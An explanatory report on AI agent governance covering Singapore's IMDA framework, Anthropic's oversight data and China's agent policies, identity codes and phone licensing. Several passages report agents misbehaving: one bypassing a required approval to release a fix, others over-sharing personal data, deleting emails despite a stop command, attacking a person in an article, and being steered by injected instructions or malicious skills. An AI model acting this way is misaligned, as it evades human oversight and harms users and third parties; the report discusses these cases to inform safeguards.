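A trial by Google and Singapore government agencies shows why the intermediate steps matter. The testers had an agent fill in applications for social assistance and checked whether it left out personal details that the applications did not need. In a significant number of cases it included them. In its recorded reasoning, the agent sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use everything it had received. In a separate exercise, some malicious instructions from a chatbot led the agent to open arbitrary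 web addresses.

IMDA recommends that organisations introduce agents gradually after testing. GovTech gave coding agents to its own staff in October 2025, at first only for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. It then prepared central logging and a list of approved connections before extending access to other agencies. IMDA also recommends alerts for suspicious behaviour, logs that nobody can delete, and another review after major changes, such as a new model.

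The government has begun to build services to support this advice. In October 2026 it released a starter kit for testing agents (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). On the same day, IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms (AsiaOne, 2026, *No single safeguard is sufficient*).

IMDA distinguishes between end users who only interact with an agent, such as a shop's customers, and employees who use one in their work. Organisations should tell customers at the start that they are talking to an agent, what it can do with their data, and which human to contact if something goes wrong. Employees also need training in the agent's typical mistakes and in the work itself. If agents take over the tasks that junior staff used to learn from, a company may have nobody who can do the work when an agent fails.

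### Do people read what they approve?

Much of this depends on humans catching mistakes, but IMDA shares the worry that people will approve requests without checking them. It warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well for a while.

Anthropic's usage study gives a partial view of how people supervise agents, because the company could follow whole sessions of its own coding agent, Claude Code, but saw only individual tool calls from its customers' agents. Besides the shift among experienced users from approving actions to interrupting them, the study found that humans were less involved in harder work. Among customers' tool calls, 87% showed some human involvement on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests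 that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

Other findings are more encouraging. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), which suggests that these users were following the work. Claude Code also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, or because they trusted it more.

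None of these figures shows whether people read what they approved, because careful and careless approvals leave the same record. To measure automation bias directly, researchers would have to mix faulty requests with good ones and count how many the approvers caught, which Anthropic's study did not do. The study's data also come mostly from programmers, who are probably better at judging an agent's work than the average traveller or office worker.

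IMDA advises organisations to track how often approvers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Very fast responses are a reasonable warning sign, but a low rejection rate is harder to interpret because it could mean that the approvers are inattentive or that the agent is reliable. If 1% of an agent's requests were faulty, even a perfectly attentive approver would have about a 13% chance of finding nothing to reject in 200 requests. A company could get a clearer answer by planting faulty requests and counting how many the approvers catch.

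The usual answer to careless approval is to request approval only for actions that are costly or irreversible. Since Anthropic found so few irreversible tool calls, most users would probably receive few enough requests to read them, though an agent that mainly sends payments would ask more often. GovTech has also reduced requests by letting its developers run agents in sandboxes, where some commands are safe enough to run without approval.

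This reply seems right but incomplete. Other governments also vary human control. China's policy on agents distinguishes three kinds of decision, and the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But asking for approval less often does not help an approver who lacks the knowledge to judge the request. IMDA gives the example of people who have an agent write software they could not review themselves.

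An agent may also get around the approval. A member of IMDA's legal group described one that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to authorise the change. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a workaround and released the fix anyway. The company had required approval at the right step but had left the agent a way to skip it. Requiring approval for a few important actions therefore makes sense only if the software prevents the agent from taking them without it.

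### What voluntary guidance can achieve

When MP Sylvia Lim asked what would lead the government to replace the voluntary framework with enforceable standards in high-risk sectors, MDDI did not specify any conditions. It said that agents and the appropriate safeguards were still evolving, and that it would keep monitoring how different sectors used agents. Teo has also said that the problems agents may cause are not yet well understood, according to Fintech News Singapore. This uncertainty is a good reason not to fix technical details in law too early, but it is also a reason for companies to be cautious about deploying agents in the meantime.

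Companies remain subject to existing law. At the launch, Teo said it was "too early" to determine how to assign liability for the agent itself but stressed that consumer protection law still applies (The Business Times, *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*). In another parliamentary answer, MDDI (2026) said courts can also apply contract law and tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence.

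This gives the framework some indirect legal force. A negligence case depends partly on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and IMDA's legal group generally agreed that a party with too few safeguards in the area it controls would not meet that standard. The group found it much harder to say how many safeguards are enough. The framework's published list of precautions is one answer. The traveller's lawyer could cite its advice on payments against the travel agency, and an agency that had asked for approval and kept the logs could cite the same advice in its defence. A court would not have to accept either argument. Companies can also write parts of the framework into their contracts, which makes those parts binding between them.

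The incentive is weaker when a company does not expect anyone to sue. The legal group warned that consumers would struggle to prove which party had caused a loss, and that stronger parties could use disclaimers to pass the risk to consumers. A stranger harmed by an agent usually has no contract to rely on. Good logs would make such cases easier to prove, but under a voluntary framework a careless company can choose not to keep any. The group suggested further study of a requirement to keep records, which would probably need legislation or rules from a sector regulator.

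By October 2026 the government was reconsidering how much to leave to guidance. Tan (2026) reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* that existing guidelines already covered agents and that the ministry was reviewing its safeguards. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was considering stronger safeguards for high-risk uses.

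## China's policy on agents: three kinds of decision and two levels of supervision

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese authorities issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of Agents, a policy document of 38 numbered items. They were the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, the internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Much of the document sets out which rules officials, standards bodies and industry associations are to write next, whereas Singapore's framework advises companies that deploy agents.

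Only ten of the 38 items deal with safety and governance. Nineteen describe fields where the authorities want more agents, including factories, hospitals and courts, and the other nine cover technology, standards and cooperation within the industry.

### What counts as an agent

Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the Opinions define agents as intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. The assistant that booked the flight to Lisbon has all five abilities. It reads the airlines' pages, keeps the traveller's request in its prompt, picks a fare, exchanges messages with the traveller and pays.

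The Chinese text, which the newsletter Sinocism prints beside an English translation, joins the five abilities with "and", so a system apparently needs all of them. But the definition sets no threshold for any of them, so it is unclear whether a chatbot that remembers past conversations and can search the web qualifies. Robots can qualify, since the items on commercial services and public safety mention "embodied agents" that clean, deliver goods or handle hazardous materials.

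Chinese companies use the word for agent, *zhinengti*, even more loosely. Until July 2026, the chat apps Doubao and Qianwen offered "agents" created by users, many of them characters with a set personality and a long memory. In *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), an article in the Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), the government researcher Huang Wenhong acknowledged that the industry did not fully agree on what an agent was. Huang defines an agent more strictly, as a system that can break down a task, use tools and complete the task within set permissions, and many of the characters on Doubao would probably not qualify.

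### Who decides what

Item 6 covers the division of decisions between a person and an agent. In the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the authorities call for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision:

- decisions reserved exclusively for the user
- decisions that need the user's authorisation
- decisions that the agent may take on its own

The user keeps the right to know what the agent does on its own and keeps the final say over it. The agent must stay within what the user authorised. All of this is subject to law, social morality and ethics. The item gives no examples and does not specify who should sort decisions into the three groups.

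In the flight booking, the agent would presumably be allowed to search and compare fares alone, because searching commits nobody to anything. Raising the £200 limit looks like a decision for the traveller only, since the limit wouldn't constrain the agent if the agent could raise it. Payment is harder to classify. The traveller asked for a flight under £200 and left a card on file, and if that counts as authorisation, the agent could buy the ticket for 5 December without asking anything further. If the traveller has to authorise the particular ticket, the agent must first show the date, which gives the traveller a chance to notice the mistake.

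It is unclear whether the agent exceeded its authority. The traveller meant 12 May, so had not authorised a ticket for 5 December. But the agent's records would contain an instruction with "12/5" in it and a fare below £200, with nothing obviously wrong. A ban on exceeding the authorisation works much better if both sides interpret the authorisation in the same way, for example because the software makes the traveller pick the date from a calendar.

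For irreversible actions, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, the user can have a meaningful final say only before the agent acts. In effect, this moves those actions from the group the agent may decide alone to the group that needs authorisation. IMDA reached a similar result more directly by listing irreversible actions among those that need human approval.

It is also unclear who the "user" is when a business stands between the agent and the customer. The travel agency chose the assistant and set its limits, while the traveller typed the request and paid. Item 6 could be read as giving either of them the final say. It gives no such say to outsiders such as the airline, or Scott Shambaugh, whom an agent attacked in an article. They would have to rely on the general condition that agents respect law and morality.

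The payments industry has begun to fill in some of the detail. On 24 August, the Payment and Clearing Association of China published a convention on agent payments, written under the guidance of the central bank. As Xinhua reported, it requires member companies to:

- work towards a "know your agent" check, modelled on the "know your customer" checks that banks already make
- define the limits of an agent's authority in an agreement with the user
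- sort agent payments into classes and control the risk with measures such as transaction limits
- handle complaints and give users an easy way to switch agent payments off
- report to the association before launching payments that an agent initiates, after assessing whether the service works, is secure and meets ethical standards

A transaction limit would have capped the traveller's loss, but a £200 limit would still have allowed the agent to buy the wrong ticket. The user agreement might have protected the traveller better, depending on whether a request typed into a chat counted as permission to pay under its terms.

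### Which agents need closer supervision

In item 11, the authorities divide agents by field of use and potential impact. For sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's regulator decide where companies may use agents. They can also require filing, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk fields, such as daily entertainment and office work, the authorities rely on companies to assess their own compliance, report information and follow platform rules, and on the industry to regulate itself.

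Filing means registering a product with the regulator, and Chinese AI companies already know the procedure from other rules. By October 2026, Beijing had accepted filings for 259 large models and registered 195 AI products, according to Science and Technology Daily. The phone assistants of Xiaomi, Samsung and Doubao had also completed filing there. Recall is less familiar for software. A company that hosts an agent on its own servers can switch it off for everyone, but nobody could recall the copies of OpenClaw on people's own computers.

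The item doesn't list the sensitive sectors, but they may include healthcare, transport, media and public security, because item 3 supports mandatory standards for agents in those fields. Geopolitechs also expects strict treatment for agents in finance, medicine, government approvals and the courts. Regulators would most likely treat the Lisbon booking as an everyday use, because it resembles the online shopping and tourism services that the Opinions promote elsewhere. But the booking also involves transport and a payment, so a travel agency can't be sure yet.

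Field of use is a rough guide to how dangerous an agent is. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent was doing ordinary office work when it deleted emails. An agent that tells hospital visitors where to park works in healthcare but can do little harm. Item 6 could correct for this. If regulators decided that deleting files always needs the user's authorisation, the rule would apply to office and hospital agents alike. The field would then determine what a company must do before release, and the kind of decision would determine what the agent may do afterwards. That seems the most sensible way to combine the two items, but the Opinions do not connect them.

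Filing and testing have another weakness, which Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering described to Science and Technology Daily in November. A conventional app has fairly fixed functions, but an agent can learn, change and call on other agents, so it may behave differently a month after a pre-release test. Wu recommends checks in advance, audits of the agent's behaviour while it runs, and tracing and evidence collection afterwards.

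### Records and platforms

Tracing depends on records. Item 7 calls for built-in rules and "guardrails" that keep agents within the law, and for work on verifiable, traceable records of what they do, possibly using blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter later. A blockchain could show that nobody had changed the log of the Lisbon booking, but not that the log was complete or that the agent had understood the date.

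The authorities want to "explore" such records, and only in key application scenarios. An ordinary booking assistant might therefore not need a special log, so a traveller could struggle to prove what the screen had shown before payment.

Item 13 covers three kinds of business that operate between an agent's maker and its user: development platforms, where people build agents; distribution platforms, where users find them; and service providers. Officials are to guide all three towards fair platform rules, user agreements and privacy policies that set out the rights and duties of suppliers and customers. ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for add-ons, is roughly equivalent to a distribution platform. Under item 9, the authorities also want tighter security for the models, interfaces and extensions that agents depend on. ClawHub's malicious skills did their damage as extensions of this kind.

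The three categories don't match the usual division between model provider, agent operator and deployer. A company such as ByteDance may run a development platform, distribute the agents built there and supply the underlying model. Item 13 leaves much of the division of duties to contracts that the platforms write. The disclaimers that worried IMDA's legal group could appear in these contracts too. Under the item, the terms should be "fair and reasonable", but the traveller would still have to accept them to use the service.

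Item 14 proposes a voluntary credit-rating scheme for companies that make, distribute or provide agents. A company could lose standing for abusing the technology, advertising falsely, hiding defects or inducing people to spend. Inducing people to spend might include a travel assistant steering customers towards the airline that pays the highest commission. Because the scheme is voluntary, companies that engage in these practices have little reason to join.

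### The convention of November 2026

Industry associations responded to item 13 within months. In July, the China Internet Association released a pact on how agents handle personal data, and Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcengine and 27 other companies were among the first to sign it, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

A broader Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development followed on 4 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Its 20 founding organisations include Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and the owner of the video app Douyin. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, led the drafting, as ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) describes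 the convention as a step to carry out the Opinions' call for self-regulation.

The convention has eight measures. Four deal mainly with trust, security, governance and users' rights. The other four concern shared infrastructure for connecting agents, compatibility between different companies' agents, wider use of agents across the economy, and broader access to the technology.

The founders promise to assess security risks in advance, monitor agents while they run, control their behaviour and cut them off when something abnormal happens. They also plan to share information about risks and handle incidents jointly. This could be valuable because a malicious skill that one marketplace removes may still be available on another. They make a weaker promise about the origin of models, plug-ins and skills, saying they will "strive" to ensure that the sources are reliable.

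The founders also want to lower the barriers between their agents, but through negotiation and with respect for each company's legitimate interests. Any of them could presumably still keep a rival's agent out of its own app. Ao Li, a vice-president of the academy that led the drafting, says connections between different companies' agents are still in technical trials.

The founding companies promised to take the lead in following the convention and to accept supervision by industry bodies and the public. However, the public has little chance of checking whether Tencent's or Alibaba's emergency cut-off works. Regularly publishing incidents and test results would make the promise easier to check.

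### Why the Opinions are not a law

The Opinions contain no start date and no penalties, although some trade reports describe them as binding rules that took effect on 15 July 2026. Xinhua, in a report carried on the government's English-language website, calls them "implementation guidelines". In item 11, the authorities tie filing, testing and recalls to existing laws, regulations and standards, so a regulator would need a basis outside the Opinions to impose any of these measures.

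The date belongs to a different set of rules, the interim measures on human-like AI interaction services, which do bind companies. The measures cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual companions. Providers may not encourage emotional dependence, manipulate users into unreasonable decisions, or offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

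Doubao and Qianwen shut down their "agent" features on the day those measures took effect, which may explain the confusion. The computer scientist Sang Jitao told Science and Technology Daily that agents for tasks such as customer service, office work or research fall outside the measures because they involve no continuing emotional interaction. On that reading, the measures would not cover the booking assistant unless the travel agency also designed it for continuing emotional interaction with customers.

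Neither item 6 nor item 11 contains the numbered levels of agents, with fixed examples at each level, that other reports describe. The three kinds of decision are not numbered, and the two approaches to supervision are not a scale on which a company could look up its product.

| Document | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation Opinions on agents | 8 May 2026 | Policy document, without penalties |
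| Measures on human-like interaction services | In force since 15 July 2026 | Binding on the services they cover |
| Revised measures on internet information services | Draft of July 2026 | None as a draft |
| Convention on agent payments | 24 August 2026 | Industry rules for the association's members |
| Self-Discipline Convention on agents | 4 November 2026 | Pledge by its founders and anyone who joins |

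Policy documents still have influence in China because officials use them to decide what to regulate and fund. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) reports lawyer Wang Xinrui's view that the Opinions give public bodies, state-owned firms and technology platforms a policy basis for pilot projects. A company that ignores item 6 breaks no rule, but the item's contents may later appear in a binding standard. The mandatory security standard for agent applications now on China's drafting plan would cover much the same ground as items 6 and 7.

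Chinese authorities can also act against agent companies under existing powers. About two weeks before the Opinions appeared, the office that reviews foreign investment blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based start-up with a general-purpose agent, and ordered the companies to unwind the deal. Beijing's internet regulator removed 57 apps and 2,337 accounts during a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI applications.

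### Who has to write the rest

The Opinions leave regulators to determine in later documents which decisions an agent may never take, whether a general instruction counts as authorisation, which sectors are sensitive, and what a company in a low-risk field must report and to whom. They also do not specify who pays when an agent buys the wrong ticket. A separate Chinese court opinion deals with disputes over AI.

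The policy divides the work among several groups and sets no deadline for any of it. The CAC and the sector regulators are to decide where agents may operate in sensitive fields. Standards bodies write the technical requirements, and associations and large companies write the rules for everyday uses. The three issuing authorities coordinate this work and adjust the supporting policies over time.

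By late 2026, China had moved fastest on identity codes for agents and the licensing of phones that carry them. Sector tiers were further behind. In October, Beijing's city government published ten measures on agents but promised only to "explore" a system of graded supervision. In September, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, had released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written under the CAC's guidance. It has one appendix on grading AI risks and another on managing the risks of agents, so it is a likely starting point for regulators who have to define the tiers. Its stated aim is to build consensus on good practice, and it does not itself create a filing system.

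Binding rules on agents may come through general internet law. In July, the CAC published a draft revision of the 2000 measures on internet information services. The draft would require anyone offering such a service in China to get approval from the telecoms authority. In 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster, the law professor Wang Limei counts agents among the forms these services now take. If regulators adopt both the draft and Wang's interpretation, even a low-risk booking assistant could need official approval, which would be hard to reconcile with the light supervision in item 11.

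### Promoting agents while restraining them

The same authorities that want limits on agents also have to spread them quickly. In its August 2025 opinions on the "AI+" initiative, the State Council (2025), China's central government, set a target for the adoption rate of new smart devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Because the target combines agents with devices, China might reach it largely through sales of new phones, even if few people let an agent pay for anything.

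In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official names privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as risks of agents, then cites the 70% target a paragraph later. The official presents development and security as supporting each other. This is plausible because people who have lost money through an agent's mistake are unlikely to use another one, and companies may invest more readily once they know the rules.

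The two aims conflict most in fields where mistakes are serious. The Opinions encourage agents that help to approve credit, draft treatment plans, review evidence for courts and process applications to the government. Regulators would probably call these fields sensitive. A local official could then be responsible for both attracting such projects and rejecting some of them. Beijing's measures offer up to 30 million yuan for eligible projects, while its graded supervision is still exploratory.

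Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It reports that many Chinese experts think American fears of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions. They argue that people can restrict an agent's computing power, spending and access, and can shut it down. This argument is strong for a payment agent with a firm spending cap, but weaker when an agent causes harm within its permissions, as with the wrong ticket. A shutdown also has to work in time, which Yue's typed command did not.

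Chinese officials also acknowledge the larger danger. The preface to TC260's framework warns that AI shows signs of accelerating its own improvement, and says people should watch whether its speed and direction escape their control.

Regulating agents as they are adopted can work if the easier uses come first. The Opinions call for moving step by step from easier applications to harder ones, which would give regulators time to learn from booking assistants before they face agents that draft treatment plans. But the safeguards, unlike the adoption target, have no deadline. If regulators have not defined the sensitive sectors by 2027, officials under pressure to meet the target will have to decide case by case which agents are too risky to promote.

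## China's identity codes for agents and its licensing of phones that carry them

In the Implementation Opinions of May 2026, Chinese authorities called for research on registration platforms and digital identities for agents, as Geopolitechs noted. Two later documents turn parts of that plan into procedures. GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven guidance documents on connecting agents, covers how an agent can obtain a unique identity code and prove it to other agents. A notice that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published on 6 November sets tests for phones, tablets and wearables sold with an agent already installed. The series is voluntary for now, but phone makers have to follow the notice because they need the ministry's licence to sell a phone in China. The notice's sentence about identity codes is weaker than some reports suggest.

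### The seven parts of GB/Z 185

The catalogue entry in PlusStd's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the part on identity codes to 22 May, two weeks after the Opinions. The China Electronics Standardization Institute led the drafting, with Huawei, Tsinghua University and others, as Ma Aiping reported in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*. (The headline counts eight documents, but official lists have seven.)

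Officials presented the series on 26 June. According to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, Zhu Meina of the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) named three problems the series should solve: agents that can't work together, weak traceability and identity management, and the high cost of innovation. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) adds that international protocols such as the Model Context Protocol have not produced a consensus and do not fully meet the industry's needs. China has therefore written its own, the Agent Interconnection Protocols.

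If the traveller to Lisbon used an assistant on a Chinese phone and the airline sold tickets through its own agent, each part of the series would cover a different piece of the booking.

| Part | What it covers | In the flight booking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General architecture | The roles of users, agents and the services between them | How the traveller, both agents and the registration service fit together |
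| 2. Identity code | How to encode, assign and manage codes | The assistant and the airline's agent each have a code |
| 3. Identity management | Registration, accounts, credentials and authentication | Each agent proves that its code is genuine |
| 4. Agent description | What an agent can do, and how to publish and update that information | The airline's agent advertises that it sells and changes tickets |
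| 5. Agent discovery | How agents find each other | The assistant finds the airline's agent |
| 6. Agent interaction | Exchanges between two agents, in groups, or a mixture | The agents discuss dates and fares, and a hotel's agent could join in |
| 7. Tool invocation | How agents call outside tools, and in what data format | The assistant calls a payment service |

The architecture in Part 1 has five "domains". The traveller is in the user domain, and both agents are in the agent domain. Services for identities, credentials and authentication make up a third domain, and services for descriptions, discovery and message routing make up a fourth. The fifth contains tools and other outside resources.

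Keeping the identity services separate from the directory of agents lets different companies run them. A platform that controlled both could refuse to register a rival's agent, or register it but rank it low in search results.

The standard probably attracts most companies because of lower costs rather than agent identity. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) cites the state broadcaster's claim that businesses will be able to plug in standard components, which would reduce development costs and bring products to market sooner.

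### How an agent gets a code and loses it

The ministry's explanation describes a life cycle much like that of a bank card:

1. A company registers its agent with an "identity registration service provider", which verifies it.
2. The provider opens an account for the agent, allocates a code and issues credentials.
3. When the agent contacts another, each authenticates the other before they do anything else.
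4. The credentials and the result of that check determine whether the agents may connect and what they may access.
5. The provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the identity.

Because a code alone is easy to copy, the agent uses its credentials to show that the code really belongs to it.

The ministry calls the code hierarchical but does not give its length or the meaning of its segments. In a phone number, which is also hierarchical, the first digits identify a country or area and the later ones a single line. An agent code might similarly identify the issuer first and then the agent. It probably needs little else, since the agent's abilities go in the separate description under Part 4.

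The ministry says each code belongs to "one single agent", but it is unclear what counts as one. Suppose a company sells ten million phones with the same assistant. If that is one agent, its code identifies the company and perhaps the software version, but not whose assistant cancelled a stranger's gym reservation. If every phone has a separate agent, the company needs ten million codes, and each can be traced to a customer. Chan and colleagues' identifiers would be more specific still, because each would cover a single session.

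The airline would learn from the exchange of credentials which agent it was dealing with and presumably which company had registered it. Like other IDs, the codes would not show that the traveller had agreed to the purchase, so two genuine agents with valid ones could still complete the sale for 5 December.

A revoked identity can also remain usable for a time. If an attacker takes over the assistant at noon and the provider suspends its identity five minutes later, an airline relying on that morning's copy of the record would still accept it. The ministry's explanation covers suspension but not how quickly others learn of it.

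A separate Chinese design, described in Xu (2026), *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper*, addresses this problem by including "freshness" among the things to verify before two agents interact, along with the agent's identity, governance status and permission to appear in searches. Registrars check applicants' evidence, and a central "Root" service accepts each version of an agent's identity and publishes a package that others can verify. The design uses signed digital credentials and a blockchain.

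### Guidance now, a mandatory code later

The letters GB mark a Chinese national standard. A plain GB standard is mandatory, a GB/T standard is recommended, and a GB/Z document offers technical guidance. In fast-moving fields, the Standardization Administration of China issues guidance first because it is quicker to agree on. Winston Ma (2026), in *Beijing Signal*, adds that issuing a document as guidance leaves room for different technical approaches.

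According to SESEC, SAC plans to make the identity-code standard mandatory after pilot organisations have tested it and given enough feedback. It has not set a date. Haidian, the Beijing district that includes the Zhongguancun technology hub, is the first pilot zone. SAC also wants standards for auditing agents and for trade between them, but has not decided whether those will be mandatory.

SESEC warns European companies that all agents operating in China may soon need a Chinese identity code. Exporters would be sensible to prepare for this, although the rule's reach will depend on how its drafters define an agent and whether they include foreign services that Chinese customers use over the internet.

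The pilots may also make the protocol look easier to follow than it is. In December 2025, 27 organisations, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom, were the first to try it. Ma Aiping quotes a representative of Inspur, another participant, who says the company turned its own experience into clauses of the standard. Companies that helped write the rules will probably find them easier to follow than small start-ups will, so SAC would learn more by recruiting some small start-ups.

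The mandatory security standard that China plans to draft could be another way of making some form of identity compulsory. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* reports that standard setters have published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools.

Few agents have codes so far. Organisers issued the first batch at a ceremony in Beijing in July, giving just over 2,000 codes to agents in key industries, according to Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). The total has probably grown since then, but OpenClaw alone has far more than 2,000 installations.

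China has a separate identity code scheme for humanoid robots. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* reported that over 28,000 robots across 200 models had codes. Each code stays with a robot from production to recycling and links to data such as joint wear and battery status.

Software agents may also end up with more than one kind of code. In October, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, where Xu works, gave the public access to its own identifier and identity network for agents, as the Securities Times reported in *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* (2026). The academy belongs to the same ministry that guided GB/Z 185. If both systems grow, an airline will need to know which registry to check for a code, or the two registries will have to recognise each other's codes.

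### One phone maker, from laboratory to update

The November notice applies to "agent terminals", which the ministry defines as phones, tablets, wearables and other telecoms devices with a preinstalled agent. China already requires such devices to pass tests and obtain a network access licence before sale. The notice extends those tests to the agent.

Take a company in Shenzhen that wants to launch a phone with an assistant that can read messages, open apps, book travel and pay. It would go through roughly these steps:

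1. **Adaptation tests.** The company has to show that the agent works properly with the phone. Xinhua lists the areas that the ministry wants to manage more strictly: the use of permissions, communications, network and data security, users' rights, and how the agent carries out tasks. The agent's developer must also publish a list of compatible models on its settings page, according to the Shanghai Securities News's *智能体终端准入新规落地* (2026).
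2. **Fraud assessment.** The company assesses how criminals could use the phone's agent for fraud, and testers evaluate its defences before launch. An assistant that reads messages and makes payments is an obvious target, since a scammer could hide an instruction to transfer money in a text message. A useful test would send it messages like that.
3. **The identity code.** The agent should have a unique code, with reference to the GB/Z 185 series.
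4. **The licence.** If the phone passes, the ministry issues the licence. The phones on sale must then match the one that the company submitted. After a major change, the company must report to the ministry and have the phone tested as required.
5. **Online upgrades.** To upgrade phones that customers already own, the company prepares a plan, submits it for expert review and seeks opinions before releasing the upgrade. The plan goes to the ministry in advance, the Shanghai Securities News reports, and has to cover the timing, the number and type of users, and the safeguards.
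6. **Access to apps.** App developers declare whether agents may use their apps. If the airline refuses, the assistant may have to leave the traveller to book the flight by hand.

App stores may offer an agent only for compatible devices. The Shanghai Securities News says stores must also either set a deadline for fixing unsafe or untested agents or remove them.

None of this guarantees that the assistant will understand its user. Xiang Ligang, who heads an industry alliance in Zhongguancun, told the newspaper that the hardest problem is reliability in an open environment, where an agent faces all kinds of app screens and vague instructions. The tests on carrying out tasks might include ambiguous dates such as "12/5", depending on the standards the testers use. Xiang wants independent security audits to become a mandatory standard for agents as well.

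### What the notice requires and what it recommends

The ministry words some of these steps more strongly than others. The wording below comes from National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), except for the last row, which follows Xinhua.

| Subject | Chinese wording | Closest English |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation tests and fraud assessment | 须 | must |
| Same agent and phone before and after the licence | 应当 | shall |
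| Reporting and testing after major changes | 应当 | shall |
| Identity code | 应参考 | should, with reference to |
| App developers' declarations | 推动 | promote, push for |

The identity code is the hardest to classify. 应 can mean "should" or "shall", and Chinese standards often use it for requirements. But 参考, "with reference to", is looser than the wording for the adaptation tests, which companies must carry out "according to" the relevant standards. The documents cited for the code are also only guidance. The ministry clearly expects agents on phones to have a unique code, but its wording allows one that does not follow GB/Z 185 in every detail.

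The headline of Winzheng's *MIIT Notice No. 42* (2026) reads "Every AI Agent Device Must Carry an Identity Code to Access the Network". This is wrong because the code belongs to the agent, not the device, and because the sentence about the code is separate from the one about what a phone must do in testing. The body of the article gives the softer wording correctly, but it describes the GB/Z series as still under development more than five months after the series was published.

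Accounts of the rule on apps differ in a similar way. Xinhua reports that the ministry is "promoting" declarations by developers. The Shanghai Securities News reports that developers must give permission by electronic signature, and that agents may not force their way into an app without it. The newspaper may include details that Xinhua left out, but a phone maker's lawyer would want to check the original text before relying on either account.

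The softer wording may not matter much to phone makers. The ministry that recommends the code also grants the licence, so a company waiting to launch a phone has little reason to treat "should" as optional. Registering an agent probably costs little compared with a delayed launch. A company whose agent runs only in the cloud needs no such licence and could wait until the code becomes mandatory.

### A checkpoint for phones

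The licence lets the ministry stop a company from selling a phone, a power that the March warnings about OpenClaw didn't provide. Because phone makers need approval before they can sell, the ministry can have an unsafe default fixed before the first customer turns on the phone, rather than having to persuade millions of users to change their settings.

Traceability could also help people outside the transaction. The Shanghai Securities News expects the code to make an agent's conduct traceable and to clarify who is responsible for security problems. If the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had carried a registered code, and the website had recorded it, Shambaugh could have asked the registration provider or a court to identify the owner instead of making a public appeal to them.

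But that agent ran on OpenClaw, which a user can install on an ordinary laptop or a rented server. Neither comes with a preinstalled agent, and a laptop without a mobile connection is probably not a telecoms device under the notice. The app store rules would extend some control to agents that people download to a phone, but they would not stop someone from installing open-source software directly on a computer. People who want to use an agent for fraud can choose an unlicensed device, so the tests will mostly protect ordinary users from badly made products and outside attackers.

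The code could cover more agents if websites and apps refused those without one. An OpenClaw user would then have to register or do without the service. Chan and colleagues wanted agents without an ID to keep their access. Chinese regulators have not yet said what a service should do with an agent that has no code.

### Slower updates and higher costs

Expert review makes most sense for an upgrade that lets an assistant do something new, such as pay without asking. The Shanghai Securities News describes manufacturers that released upgrades first and filed the paperwork afterwards. That would make the tests before sale almost pointless, because a maker could get a cautious agent approved and soon replace it with a less cautious one.

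The same review could do harm by delaying security fixes. If researchers discover that a hidden line in a web page can make the assistant send out a user's contacts, attackers can keep using the flaw while the fix is under review. Neither Xinhua nor the Shanghai Securities News mentions a faster route for urgent repairs. The ministry could allow makers to release a fix at once and submit it for review afterwards, provided the fix gives the agent no new abilities or permissions.

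Much of an agent may also run outside the phone. If the language model is on a company's servers, the developer can replace it without sending an upgrade to the device. If regulators treat this as a major change, makers may need new tests every time they switch models, possibly several times a year. Otherwise, the agent customers use may behave quite differently from the one that passed the tests. Testing a fixed list of risky tasks after each change of model, without repeating the whole licensing process, seems a reasonable compromise.

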